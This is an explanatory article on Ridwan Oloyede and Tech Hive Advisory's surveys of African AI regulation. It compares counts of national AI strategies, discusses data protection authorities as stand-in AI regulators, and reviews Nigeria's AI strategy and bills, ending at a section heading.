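# Ridwan Oloyede on AI governance and national AI policy in Africa

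## Ridwan Oloyede, Tech Hive Advisory and their survey of African AI rules

Ridwan Oloyede is a Nigerian lawyer who works on data protection and artificial intelligence (AI) regulation in Africa. He co-founded Tech Hive Advisory, a research and consulting firm that follows technology rules across the continent. In March 2024 he and Dorcas Tsebee published a survey of what Africa's 55 countries had done about AI. People debating how African states should govern AI often start by citing how many already have a strategy or a law, but the published counts disagree.

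Oloyede began his career as a litigator, though he had hoped to avoid the courtroom. According to The PAL Magazine's undated profile, *Ridwan Oloyede*, he spent two and a half years in litigation before joining Famsville Solicitors, a commercial law firm, where he set up and led the technology law practice while still a junior associate. He holds a master's degree in law and technology from Tilburg University in the Netherlands. On "The Data Diva" Talks Privacy Podcast, he said he became interested in data protection in about 2016, first worked in it professionally in 2017 and started his own consulting company in 2019.

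His current job title is less clear. PrivCon Nigeria's *Ridwan Oloyede*, a speaker biography, lists him as an Associate Director at the Center for Law and Innovation in Kigali, Rwanda, which does legal research and trains lawyers. The PAL Magazine lists him as a Director there. A promotion could explain the difference, but neither page is dated, so this is only a reasonable guess. The podcast's host, Debbie Reynolds, introduced him as an "emerging technologies and tech policy lead" from Rwanda and named no employer. She may well have meant his Tech Hive job, since The PAL Magazine says he leads the firm's AI governance and technology policy teams.

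Oloyede told Reynolds that one reason for doing surveys was that outside commentary on Africa had long been based on very little information, and "global" reports used to skip the continent entirely. Even in the past year, he had come across research with an outdated count of African data protection laws.

To fill that gap, Tech Hive Advisory has published a roundup of African data protection for every year from 2020 to 2024 on its *Reports* page. The page also has reviews of Nigerian technology policy, quarterly notes on bills in Nigeria's National Assembly, and one-off studies of subjects such as digital lending and cookies. Every two months, the firm also publishes a digest of new laws, fines and AI plans. The AI survey has had two editions, in 2024 and 2025.

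The firm also sells advice on subjects including privacy compliance, cybersecurity and "regulatory intelligence", and Oloyede advises companies in Africa, Europe and the Middle East. The PAL Magazine mentions two products in development, a compliance tool for Africa and the Middle East and a teaching platform backed by one of the world's largest technology companies. The firm's commercial interests conflict, because new rules bring a compliance adviser more work but the clients who pay for that work usually want rules that are easy to follow. These interests matter more when the firm recommends one style of regulation over another than when it reports facts anyone can check, such as whether Benin has an AI strategy.

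### Strategies, policies and laws

A national AI strategy is a government's plan that sets goals and lists projects, sometimes with a budget. A national AI policy states the principles a government means to follow. The two overlap heavily in practice, and the choice of title can depend on local habit. Neither binds private companies or citizens, whereas a law creates duties that a regulator or court can enforce.

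Mauritius has both non-binding and binding measures. Its 2018 AI strategy suggests setting up ethics committees, but companies don't have to follow the suggestion. Since 2021, the country's Financial Services Commission has required any firm that offers investment advice through AI to have a licence and risk management procedures.

In a footnote to *State of AI Regulation in Africa*, Tsebee and Oloyede (2024) define AI regulation as the "strategic policy measures" by which African countries or organisations manage AI. These measures may be strategies, policies or "targeted legal interventions", and their aims include preparing for AI, enabling its use and profiting from it, as well as reducing its risks. Under this definition, Benin's plan to become a digital hub for West Africa counts as AI regulation even though it imposes no rules on anyone.

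There is a decent case for defining "regulation" so widely. A survey of AI statutes alone would have found none in March 2024, and strategies show where governments are heading. But anyone who sees only the title, or a statistic quoted from the text, could wrongly assume that "regulation" means binding rules.

### How the 2024 survey counts

The survey is desk research with no methods section, and Tsebee and Oloyede do not define when a government counts as having "adopted" a document. Their 129 footnotes cite government texts, regulators' decisions, news stories and some posts on LinkedIn and X. The survey was current when Tech Hive Advisory released it on 18 March 2024, since nearly all the access dates fall between 3 and 12 March.

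They found five countries with a national AI strategy (Algeria, Benin, Ghana, Mauritius and Senegal) and one, Rwanda, with a national AI policy. Fifteen had a task force, council, agency or other expert body for AI. None had enacted an AI-specific law.

They also describe seven trends. Governments are adopting national strategies; writing policies, roadmaps and charters; setting up expert bodies; endorsing ethical principles; joining international negotiations on AI; attempting legislation; and making rules for single sectors such as finance. The executive summary lists eight because it counts the role of data protection authorities, a sub-heading in the body, as a separate trend.

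The evidence is stronger for some of the trends than for others. There are specific examples of African participation in international negotiations. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and six African states had called for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons as early as 2018. The evidence for the legislative trend is weaker. Tsebee and Oloyede list Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and Zimbabwe as countries that were attempting an AI law or had announced plans for one. In Uganda, the deputy speaker of parliament had only asked for a law. Kenya had gone further, with its president telling a minister to start drafting one.

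The figure of fifteen expert bodies is also not a count of AI regulators, since Tsebee and Oloyede say that regulation is not the only job of such bodies. Another footnote lists the countries without naming their bodies, and the main text identifies bodies in only five of them. Egypt's National Council for Artificial Intelligence, which dates from 2019 and is chaired by a minister, helps to carry out national strategy. Nigeria's centre for AI and robotics promotes research. The bodies in Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda deal with the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a label that covers AI and several other technologies.

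Mauritius may not belong among the fifteen. Shehu and Onunwa (2025), in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, write that its 2018 strategy proposed an AI council and that the government was only then setting up an AI unit in a ministry. An earlier body may have existed in between, but this can't be checked from the 2024 footnote.

The count of zero AI laws depends on how one classifies the Mauritian rules on automated investment advice. Tsebee and Oloyede treat them as sector regulation, while Shehu and Onunwa call them a "specific law" with a narrow scope. The count is correct for general AI statutes passed by a parliament, but some African regulators had binding rules on AI. Besides the Mauritian rules, Nigeria's securities regulator had issued rules on robo-advisers, and Egypt had a statute on financial technology that covers them.

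### Five strategies or seven

Three days before Tech Hive released the survey, Brookings (2024), the Washington think tank, published a commentary listing seven African countries with "drafted" national AI strategies. Four countries appear on both lists. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that compares national policies, later gave adoption dates for most of the continent's strategies in *AI governance in Africa*, which includes information up to April 2026. The three sources compare as follows.

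| Country | Tsebee and Oloyede, March 2024 | Brookings, March 2024 | OECD, year of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Strategy | Not on the list | 2024 |
| Benin | Strategy | Strategy | 2023 |
| Egypt | Mentioned, not counted | Strategy | 2020 |
| Ghana | Strategy | Strategy | 2023 |
| Mauritius | Strategy | Strategy | 2018 |
| Rwanda | Policy | Strategy | 2022 |
| Senegal | Strategy | Strategy | 2023 |
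| Tunisia | Roadmap, strategy in progress | Strategy | 2022 |

Rwanda is the easy case because everyone is looking at the same document, its National AI Policy, which Tsebee and Oloyede classify by its title. Tunisia's classification depends on how finished a plan has to be. Tsebee and Oloyede say it has a roadmap and that its strategy is still to come.

Without a stated test for adoption, it is unclear whether Ghana should count. The evidence for including it is a footnote citing a "final validation exercise" in October 2022. Validation normally means that officials and outside experts agree on a near-final text, and formal government approval is a separate step. If adoption requires approval, the footnote does not show that Ghana qualifies, and the count falls from five to four. Brookings avoids this problem by referring to drafted strategies, since a validated text has already been drafted.

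Tsebee and Oloyede count policies more strictly. They exclude Ghana's AI policy because it was a draft awaiting approval, and they also exclude the drafts from Ethiopia and Nigeria. Including drafts would have raised the number of national AI policies from one to four.

No definition explains why Egypt is missing from the five. The survey mentions Egypt's AI strategy in passing, when it describes the national council's role in carrying the strategy out, and the footnote there links to the ministry's page on AI. Yet the only national document the survey lists for Egypt is a 2023 charter on responsible AI. The omission looks like an oversight. Tech Hive Advisory's later *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa*, for January and February 2025, supports that reading, because it reports a second edition of Egypt's strategy and says that it builds on the first.

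Conversely, only Tsebee and Oloyede counted Algeria. They cite a 2020–2030 strategy from January 2021, while the OECD dates Algeria's adoption to 2024. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May & June)*, from 2026, describes Algeria as still "developing" a national AI strategy. The three accounts would be consistent if Algeria were working on a successor, but the update mentions no earlier strategy.

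Together, the two March 2024 lists show eight countries with a national AI plan of some kind. The OECD's dates give seven for the end of 2023, the same seven as Brookings, excluding a puzzling entry for Zimbabwe. The OECD lists Zimbabwe under both 2023 and 2026, but Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa* for July and August 2025 reports that the country had only then secured UNESCO's help to develop a strategy. "Five" is therefore a low figure for the continent, defensible only if one counts just the documents with "strategy" in the title and leaves out Egypt.

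### The second edition and later counts

Tech Hive Advisory released the second edition, *State of AI Regulation in Africa* (2025), on 1 April 2025, promising an updated analysis and fuller recommendations. The announcement lists no authors or totals, so it gives no basis for crediting the edition to Oloyede personally or for comparing its figures with the earlier five, one and fifteen. The introductory text is almost the same as in 2024, except that it lists more hurdles to AI in Africa. The first edition named infrastructure, governance and regulation, and the second adds funding, skills, access to data, and social and environmental problems.

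African countries were releasing AI strategies quickly by then. Global Center on AI Governance's *African Countries Are Racing to Create AI Strategies* counts four in six months, from Zambia, Egypt (the second edition), Lesotho and Kenya. Zambia's government launched its strategy in October 2024, but Tech Hive reported the official publication only in its digest for January and February 2025, so a survey in December could reasonably have either included it or left it out.

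Counted on the same basis, the number of African countries with a national AI plan roughly doubled between 2024 and April 2026, from seven or eight to the 17 in the OECD's table. The published counts show a larger rise, from five to 17, mainly because the OECD includes Egypt's and Tunisia's plans and Rwanda's policy, which already existed when Tsebee and Oloyede made their 2024 count.

The count of seventeen is uncertain. The OECD lists Lesotho both as having adopted a strategy and as still developing one. It omits Cameroon, which unveiled a strategy in July 2025, according to Tech Hive's digest for that summer. A count that includes published drafts may also have to be revised, because governments can withdraw them. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy after readers found fictitious AI-generated references in it, and Tech Hive's digest for May and June 2026 reports that a new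 expert panel will redraft the text.

The same digest describes Mozambique, Rwanda and Tanzania setting up dedicated AI authorities. If these get real powers, the old category of "expert bodies", which grouped research centres with ministerial councils, will no longer be very useful.

In a review that Column Content published in October 2025, Shehu and Onunwa tried to look beyond whether documents exist by scoring 20 countries on twelve criteria, for a maximum of 24 points. Three criteria cover the strategy itself, three cover implementation (budget, public participation and working projects), three cover law, ethics and monitoring, and three cover regional ties, international ties and foreign investment. Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest with 20 each, followed by Kenya and Mauritius with 19 each. Tech Economy, a Nigerian outlet, reports 18 for Nigeria, whose strategy it still calls a draft.

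The survey's main finding is that over half of the 20 countries had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or monitoring to it. According to the country notes, Egypt has progress indicators at one, three and five years but no budget lines. Ethiopia's 2025 budget includes 1.13 billion birr (about $7.7 million) for its AI institute, but the country has no clear indicators. Kenya committed 152 billion shillings (about $1.1 billion), mainly for infrastructure, while its AI bill remained a draft.

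The scores are less trustworthy than the notes. A country can earn as many points for attracting foreign AI investment as for having a legal framework, which is how Ethiopia scores 20 out of 24 with no AI law and weak monitoring. The sourcing is also uneven. The review relies on press items and social media posts, and two of the links behind its figures for Egyptian investment carry a ChatGPT tracking tag. Still, Shehu and Onunwa examine whether strategies are funded and monitored, which the 2024 survey's count of strategies does not show.

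## Data protection law as Africa's first AI regulation

Tsebee and Oloyede found no AI-specific law in Africa in March 2024, but they thought existing law already limited how companies could use AI. Most African countries had a data protection law, which sets general rules on how companies and public bodies may collect and use information about people. Most of those countries also had a data protection authority to enforce it.

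Tsebee and Oloyede argued that data protection laws apply to many AI systems, even if the laws never mention AI, because those systems train on personal data or use it to reach conclusions about people. The laws also require personal data to be used fairly and give people a right not to have a machine alone make decisions that seriously affect them, two safeguards that suit AI particularly well. Data protection authorities have started to use their powers on AI, mostly through studies and guidelines and occasionally by stopping a product. Tsebee and Oloyede therefore saw the authorities as "increasingly positioned to become the proxy regulators of AI technology", meaning that they would end up supervising AI because nobody else had the job.

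That is a forecast, and they add that much remains to be done. They repeated it in an article they co-wrote for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The forecast has held up fairly well. In March 2026 the technology news site TechCabal published *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor*, about governments that revise these laws to cover AI without waiting for a separate statute.

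### The number of laws and authorities

Each element of the argument became more common among Africa's 55 countries during 2024. The last row of the table comes from Tech Hive Advisory's *Roundup on Data Protection in Africa 2024*, a summary of an event on 17 December 2024. Oloyede was one of three speakers at the event, but the summary does not attribute the figures to any of them.

| Source | Date | Data protection law | Authority | Right on automated decisions | Fairness principle |
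|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsebee and Oloyede | March 2024 | 37 | 29 | 33 | 30 |
| IAPP | April 2024 or later | 39 | 33 | 35 | 32 |
| Tech Hive Advisory | December 2024 | 40 | Not given | About 36 | Not given |

The rise from 37 laws to 40 matches the three new laws that Tech Hive lists for 2024, in Cameroon, Ethiopia and Malawi. *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws* (Raji, Wilder and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar count of 38 at the end of March 2024. The figure of 40 may now be out of date, but neither TechCabal's article nor Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa’s Data Protection Reforms*, a review of seven countries from the same month, gives a new total.

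For the proxy argument, the number of countries with a law but no authority matters more than a difference of one or two in the count of laws. In March 2024, 18 countries had no data protection law, and another eight had a law but no authority. Lesotho passed its law in 2011 and had still not appointed its commission in 2026, according to Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* (2026). Such countries count towards the 37 with a law, even though they have no proxy regulator.

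### What the two safeguards can do about a biased system

The most detailed account of how the safeguards apply to AI comes from Kenya. Its Office of the Data Protection Commissioner wrote a *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), which is still a draft according to PPC Land's *Kenya forces impact assessments on recommendation engines and 7 other AI uses*. The note covers companies and public bodies that build, buy or use AI systems that process the personal data of people in Kenya. It also treats a risk score or prediction about someone as personal data, so a lender can't avoid the law by arguing that the applicant never supplied the score.

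Section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act gives people rights when a decision is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. The organisation must tell the person that the decision was automated, explain the logic on request, and let them contest the result before a human who has the authority to change it. In one of the note's examples, an insurer's model rejects a claim as likely fraud. The insurer must explain the main factors behind the rejection, and a qualified person must examine the claim afresh.

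It is not entirely clear whether an automated system may make a significant decision before a human is involved. One duty in the note forbids significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, but the duties after it give people a way to challenge such decisions, which implies that they happen. If the right amounts to review on request, it helps only people who know about it and ask.

The fairness principle applies to the whole system, even without a complaint. Under the Kenyan note, AI must not "arbitrarily disadvantage" people or use their data in unexpected or harmful ways. A lender, for instance, should test whether its credit model produces unjustified bad outcomes for some groups of applicants. A separate Kenyan rule on solely automated decisions requires organisations to process data in a way that eliminates bias and discriminatory effects.

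According to TechCabal, a July 2025 study of ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa found consistent bias against small businesses led by women. At one large Nigerian lender, women's approval rate was 23% lower because of the training data, although their repayment record was 17% better.

Suppose such a lender operated under the Kenyan rules and a woman it had turned down asked for human review. The reviewer might approve her loan, but her file and its low score would not show that the model underrates women in general. The model would go on scoring everyone else as before. The lender could also avoid the right by having an employee take part in each decision. Approving the model's decisions without reviewing them should not count as meaningful involvement, but an authority would have to investigate to find out whether the employee did anything more.

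Under the fairness principle, an authority could tell the lender to compare approval and repayment rates for men and women and to fix the model. This is the better tool for bias, but the lender needs to know applicants' sex to run the comparison, and Kenyan law classes sex as sensitive personal data. Tsebee and Oloyede anticipated this difficulty and recommended "safe harbours" that would let developers use sensitive information in experiments to reduce bias. The principle also doesn't specify how large a gap in approval rates is acceptable, so the authority has to judge that and whether the lender's explanation for the gap is sound.

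The 33 African countries with a right on automated decisions also differ in how strong that right is. Future of Privacy Forum finds that most African provisions closely follow Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation. Ghana's 2012 law, however, requires only that people be notified of an automated decision. A Ghanaian bill from October 2025 would go further and require outcomes to be explainable, contestable and subject to human oversight.

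Angola has proposed the most thorough changes. In March 2025 its data protection agency opened a consultation on revising the country's 2011 law, with a section devoted to AI. Several of the draft articles that Future of Privacy Forum describes would help the woman in the lending example:

- Article 33 extends the right to "semi-automated" decisions with legal effects, so adding an employee to the process would no longer be an easy way out.
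- Article 23 requires a lender to explain the algorithm and criteria behind a credit decision, and to tell applicants when a credit report led to a refusal.
- Article 37 lets people challenge an AI system's decisions, demand human participation and receive equal treatment.
- Article 38 makes organisations involved in AI systems set up data management practices that prevent discrimination.

The draft also criminalises the unauthorised scraping of personal data, which AI developers often rely on for training material. The right in Article 33 does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract or when the person has explicitly consented. This is a large exception, because a lender could claim one or the other for almost any loan. The organisation would still have to explain its criteria, within the limits of trade secrecy. If Angola adopts the text, its data protection authority will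 no longer be a proxy AI regulator, because it will be enforcing explicit AI rules.

### What authorities have done so far

Morocco's data protection authority acted first, imposing a seven-month moratorium on facial recognition in 2019. It later extended the moratorium to the end of 2020, which gave it time to consult the public and interested organisations, and published two opinions on the technology that year. Senegal's authority refused in 2023 to let a company monitor employees with facial recognition, citing significant privacy risks. It also issued a directive limiting the use of biometric data at work. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the company had to find a less intrusive way to record attendance. The 2024 survey gives these two countries as examples, and the IAPP article adds Kenya's 2023 suspension of Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to give them a digital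 identity.

These cases show that an authority can stop an AI product with powers it already has. All three concern faces or eyes, though, so the data is obviously sensitive and the authority can object without examining a model. As Tsebee and Oloyede describe them, none was decided on the fairness principle or the right on automated decisions, the two safeguards their argument emphasises. The cases are therefore weak evidence that authorities can find and correct bias in a model for lending or hiring.

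Digital lending comes closer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, AI credit scoring has led to several landmark decisions, and Kenya's data protection authority has issued many decisions, some against repeat offenders. The Forum does not say whether any of them dealt with a biased model. The repeat offences suggest that the penalties do not always deter violations.

Much of the remaining activity is guidance. Senegal advised financial firms in 2018 to build data protection into new technology such as AI, and Mauritius published a guide to health data and AI in 2020. Côte d'Ivoire's authority began a study of several technologies, including AI and drones, and asked the public to contribute. Kenya's 2026 draft note does not force anyone to change a system, but it is much more specific than a statement of principles. One example concerns a public hospital that gives patient records to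 a company building a commercial diagnostic tool. Because the hospital collected the records for treatment, it would need a further assessment and separate legal authority before handing them over.

### When the state holds the data

Aishat Salami and Oloyede examine a harder case, the government itself, in a chapter on digital identity and surveillance for *African Data Protection Laws* (2024), edited by Atuguba, Hennemann and colleagues. The chapter mostly covers identity systems, which overlap with AI where governments use facial recognition and other biometric matching.

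They accept that digital identity has benefits. Nigeria used it to remove about 60,000 non-existent workers from the civil service payroll. But digital identity can also shut people out. In Uganda, up to a third of adults reportedly could not get health care and social services because they lacked a national identity card.

Salami and Oloyede worry most that a database built for one purpose will be used for another. By 2019, fifty African countries required people to register their SIM cards, and governments in Ghana, Nigeria, Uganda and Zambia have since required users to link their cards to a national identity record. With both records, the state can work out who is calling, from where and when. Governments usually say this reduces crime, but Salami and Oloyede found little evidence for it. They also report that Uganda's government used facial recognition cameras to arrest protesters. In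 Nigeria, a minister announced in 2022 that law enforcement would have access to the national identity database, and a request for information about safeguards went unanswered.

Some governments were introducing such systems without a data protection law, as in Guinea-Bissau, or with a law but no supervisory authority, as in Guinea. Salami and Oloyede counted 36 countries with a law when they wrote, but their footnote lists 37, and two of those, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, also appear in their list of countries without one.

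They argue that even a good law may not be enough, because "the government is capable of disregarding its provisions". Raji and colleagues examined the data protection laws of 20 African countries and found that all of them cover public bodies as well as private ones. In practice, though, an authority that depends on the government for its budget and appointments has to confront that government to enforce the law. The successful challenge in the chapter came from Kenya's High Court, which in 2021 halted the Huduma Namba identity programme for lack of data safeguards and ordered the government to assess the effects on people's data.

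Salami and Oloyede recommend independent authorities with power over public bodies and independent approval of surveillance. They also recommend more openness about the surveillance technology governments buy, and an assessment of its risks to data protection and human rights before the state deploys it. Ghana's 2025 bill would move in the opposite direction on at least one point, by dropping the 2012 law's requirement that a minister certify that a national security exemption applies.

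The chapter makes the proxy argument look weaker for policing and public services than for private companies. Tsebee and Oloyede mention the debate over authorities' independence, but they give no example of an authority stopping a government AI system.

### Too few staff

Tsebee and Oloyede themselves give one of the best examples of the capacity problem. From 2016 to 2022, the Mauritian authority could not get approval for essential posts, including data protection officers and a legal executive. Nobody replaced the staff who left, and the budget was too small. The authority published its guide on health data and AI in the middle of this period. An understaffed authority can evidently still write guidance, but it would struggle to hire the specialists needed to test a hospital's diagnostic model.

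Beyond Mauritius, Tech Hive Advisory lists reported funding concerns in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Cenfri notes that South Africa's regulator, one of the best resourced on the continent, has trouble keeping skilled staff. The IAPP article sensibly advises authorities to invest in training, but that is hard to do when governments won't fund it.

All 20 laws that Raji and colleagues studied require a dedicated data protection authority and allow financial and criminal penalties, and 17 also provide for administrative sanctions. Only 13 let individuals bring their own claims, so people covered by the other seven depend more heavily on the authority to act. Only 11 extend to organisations abroad, which is a serious gap because so many AI services come from foreign companies. Since the study analyses the text of the laws, it can't show how often authorities use these powers.

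Recent fines show that some do. Nigeria's authority fined the television company MultiChoice 766 million naira (about $500,000) in July 2025 for unlawful data transfers and intrusive processing, and Kenya's fined a school 4.55 million shillings (about $35,000) in 2023 over photographs of children. As TechCabal describes them, neither case was about AI.

Cenfri, a South African think tank that works on financial regulation, would give sector regulators more of the work. Financial regulators often have more money and experience than a new data protection authority, and they know the products. They could write detailed rules under the authority's supervision or draft guidance jointly with it. South Africa already allows something similar. Its data protection regulator has issued codes of conduct that the banking and credit bureau associations drafted for their members.

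This would probably help with credit scoring, where bias is well documented and a capable regulator often exists. It would help less with police cameras or with software that screens job applicants in many industries. Rules drafted by an industry may also favour it. Cenfri would keep the general law and the authority's oversight, so its proposal is closer to Tsebee and Oloyede's position than it first appears. They too recommend sector-specific rules, and in their IAPP article they urge authorities to work with competition, consumer and human rights bodies.

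### Harms without personal data

Some AI harms fall outside data protection law, so more staff would not solve every problem. A farming app could give ruinous advice based only on weather and soil data. An AI company could drive out competitors or strain a weak electricity grid. Tsebee and Oloyede say that African rules often neglect competition, energy and the environment, and a data protection authority has no obvious power over any of these.

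Mercy King'ori, who leads the Future of Privacy Forum's work in Africa and contributed to the 2024 survey, told TechCabal that "current data protection laws really don't cover all aspects of digital governance". Some national AI strategies describe similar gaps in the rules on automated decisions, and South Africa's policy framework considers a separate AI law to complement the country's data protection law. Kenya is pursuing a separate AI law while also using data protection law. Its Senate received an AI bill in February 2026, and the data protection authority's draft guidance is dated five months later.

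## Nigeria's AI strategy and bills

The AI bill that has come closest to passing in Nigeria would make the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) the main AI regulator, rather than the country's data protection authority. NITDA develops Nigeria's technology industry and leads much of its AI policy.

In March 2024, Tsebee and Oloyede recorded many AI initiatives in Nigeria, most of them unfinished. NITDA was leading work on a national AI policy but had not yet published it. The minister responsible for the digital economy had announced an accompanying strategy that would set specific targets and projects. Nigeria also had a national centre for AI and robotics. A 2021 bill had failed, and two bills from 2023 had passed first reading, the formal introduction of a bill, in the House of Representatives. NITDA was also planning a code of practice on generative AI, systems that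 produce text, images or other content. The securities regulator had gone furthest, with rules that require automated investment advisers to register and control their algorithms to limit harm and bias.

The 2024 survey is also the best available guide to Oloyede's views on Nigeria. There is no known statement by him alone on the strategy or the later bills, though he may well have made one in an interview or on a panel. In the survey, Tsebee and Oloyede describe the Nigerian bills without assessing them. They remark that African governments seemed to be racing to pass the continent's first AI law, and they recommend enforcing existing laws before writing new ones. That advice would be a reason not to rush a Nigerian statute, but they do not apply it to Nigeria.

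### The strategy

The Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy released a draft *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in August 2024. The news site Nairametrics reported a launch the following April in *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity* (2025). The OECD's policy database gives the publication date as September 2025 in its entry *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026).

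The published version covers 2025 to 2029 and aims to make Nigeria a global leader in ethical and inclusive AI. The ministry leads the work, and NITDA carries out much of it. Victoria Adaramola's IAPP article, *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, highlights the strategy's governance proposals, which include national AI principles, a regulatory body for AI and a risk management framework. Adaramola works at Tech Hive Advisory and contributed to the 2024 survey, but she wrote the article alone, so it isn't evidence of Oloyede's views.

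NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists about 150 contributors in the copy on the national AI centre's website. They come from universities, ministries, Nigerian banks and payment companies, and foreign firms such as Google, Meta and Huawei. The list includes Alex Tsado, who later became a prominent critic of Nigeria's plans to regulate AI, but not Oloyede or Tech Hive Advisory.

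The centre has since published a list of achievements, *Two Years of Nigeria's National AI Strategy* (2026). It includes six Nigerian language models, more than 6,000 hours of speech data and support for 45 researchers and startups. It also includes an award from a conference in May 2024, three months before the ministry released its draft. The list is a useful record of Nigerian achievements in AI, but it is weak evidence that the strategy caused them.

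The strategy had little legal backing. According to TechCabal's *Why Nigeria’s AI future depends on politics, not just policy* (2025), the minister, Bosun Tijani, had won the president's approval to make AI an economic priority, but legislation was slow to follow.

### Seven bills since 2021

The shortage of AI law is not for want of bills. Adaramola lists seven that deal with AI in whole or in part.

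| Introduced | Bill | Proposed regulator | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AI and Robotics Research Regulatory Agency Bill | A new agency | Did not complete the process |
| 2023 | National AI and Robotics Sciences Bill | Not given | First reading |
| 2023 | Control of Usage of AI Technology Bill | A new council | First reading |
| 2024 | National AI Regulatory Authority Bill | A new authority | First reading |
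| 2024, revised 2025 | National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill | NITDA | Third reading under way in July 2026 |
| 2025 | National AI Commission (Establishment) Bill | A new commission | Introduced |
| 2025 | Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill | NITDA | Introduced |

In December 2024, according to Adaramola, lawmakers combined the AI bills from 2021 to 2024 for second reading, the debate on a bill's general principles. The bills still propose at least five different regulators, so lawmakers seem to agree that AI should be supervised but not on which body should do it.

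The digital sovereignty bill is mainly about foreign technology companies, which would have to store Nigerian users' data in Nigeria and get NITDA's approval before sending it abroad. Those that train AI on Nigerian data would pay 2% of their Nigerian revenue into a national AI fund. Adaramola points out that the approval rule may conflict with the Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023, which allows many transfers without a regulator's permission. Before this bill existed, Tsebee and Oloyede had named data localisation, the requirement to keep data in the country, as an obstacle to AI in Africa.

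The digital economy bill has made the most progress. Most of it covers electronic contracts, digital signatures and online government services, with one chapter on AI. It reached the Senate in July 2024, according to a law firm's summary, Stren & Blan Partners' *E-Governance Unlocked*. Since then, officials have repeatedly said that it was about to become law:

- On 10 November 2025 the National Assembly Library Trust Fund's *Digital Economy Bill Poised for Presidential Assent* (2025) expected the bill to reach President Bola Tinubu that week. Tijani expected a signature within the month, according to allAfrica's *Tijani - Tinubu Will Sign Landmark Digital Bill Into Law This Month*.
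- Early in 2026, lawmakers were aiming for the end of March, according to Techpoint Africa's *Nigeria eyes passage of AI law to lead regulation push in Africa*.
- On 9 July 2026 THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) quoted Shuaib Salisu, the senator who sponsors the bill. He said it was in third reading, the final vote, and would pass in a few weeks.

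Lawmakers then went on holiday until September (Ogundapo, 2026, *NASS Roundup*, Premium Times). The bill appears to have had no final vote or signature since, so as of early December 2026 it is probably not yet law.

The text has also changed. The version described below is the National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025), which runs to 58 pages. In July 2026 Salisu described a 78-page document, which lawmakers had amended again to match a United Nations convention on cybercrime. The National Assembly's online tracker lists the 2025 version but gives no dates for its readings.

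### A refused loan in Lagos

Suppose a lender in Lagos uses an algorithm that denies a market trader a loan. This example, which is not from Oloyede's analysis, illustrates how the laws and bills differ.

The Nigeria Data Protection Act already gives the trader a right not to face a significant decision that a machine makes alone. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law or made with the person's consent. Even then, the lender must let her give her side, contest the refusal and ask for a human to step in. If the lender ignores her, she can complain to the Nigeria Data Protection Commission or sue for damages. Suing would be difficult because she would have to show what she lost because of the refusal.

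Consumer protection law is less help to the trader. The Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 prohibits misleading claims and unfair contract terms, but she has no contract. She would have a better case if the lender had advertised guaranteed approval. The commission that enforces the act held an event on fair and responsible AI in March 2024.

Neither law makes it easy for her to find out whether the model treats women or people from her neighbourhood worse than others. In *Ambition Without Architecture* (2026), an allAfrica opinion piece, Godwin Agaba Ochube goes further and argues that biased algorithms largely fall outside the Data Protection Act. That is too strong, since the act's fairness duty could cover a biased credit model, though the commission would have to look for the bias.

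The 2025 bill would make the lender's duties much more explicit. The lender's system would have to be fair, explainable and subject to meaningful human oversight, and people would need a way to contest decisions and get redress. The lender would also have to check for discriminatory outcomes, including indirect bias, and keep records good enough for an outside audit. These duties would apply even if an employee takes part in the decision.

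Press accounts describe stricter rules than the bill's 2025 text contains. According to Techpoint Africa's *Nigeria AI law*, a compliance guide in a series that the outlet describes as "powered by AI", the bill names credit scoring as high-risk and requires a yearly impact statement from the lender. The 2025 text does neither. It lets NITDA classify AI systems by risk later, with the minister's approval. NITDA would probably then classify a lending model as high-risk, because it would have to consider how severe the harm is and whether vulnerable groups are affected. The yearly report in the bill comes from the minister and covers AI across the country. The lender must assess its system's impact in proportion to the risk. The bill sets no timetable for this, although NITDA could demand an assessment.

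The guide may describe a later draft. Salisu said in July 2026 that the bill divides AI systems into "about four or five" categories with different requirements, which sounds closer to the guide than to the 2025 text.

If the lender broke the rules, NITDA could order it to fix the problem, compensate the trader, give up its profits from the violation or pay a penalty. The maximum penalty is 10 million naira (about $7,300) or 2% of the lender's revenue in Nigeria for the previous year, whichever is higher. A lender with revenue of 2 billion naira would face a penalty of up to 40 million naira.

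The Data Protection Act already has the same penalty formula for organisations that the commission classes as of major importance, and it also allows compensation orders. The bill would mainly let a second regulator impose such penalties, and for a wider set of failures.

The AI chapter has no procedure for individual complaints, so the trader would still have to sue or depend on NITDA deciding to investigate. The lender could also argue that it is too small to do much testing, because the bill adjusts each duty to a company's technical and economic capacity.

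NITDA would not be very independent either. The bill requires it to follow the minister's general policy directions and to get the minister's approval for any risk classes. The bill also applies to public institutions, so NITDA would supervise AI in other parts of the government while answering to one of its ministers. Adaramola reads the bill as giving NITDA the lead on AI and the data protection commission a supporting role. If the bill passes, the commission will no longer be the likely proxy regulator in Nigeria.

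A large lender might also answer to the central bank. On 10 November 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let the bank designate major financial technology companies for closer supervision, according to allAfrica's *Senate Passes Bill to Place Major Fintechs Under CBN Regulation* (2026).

### Permission before launch

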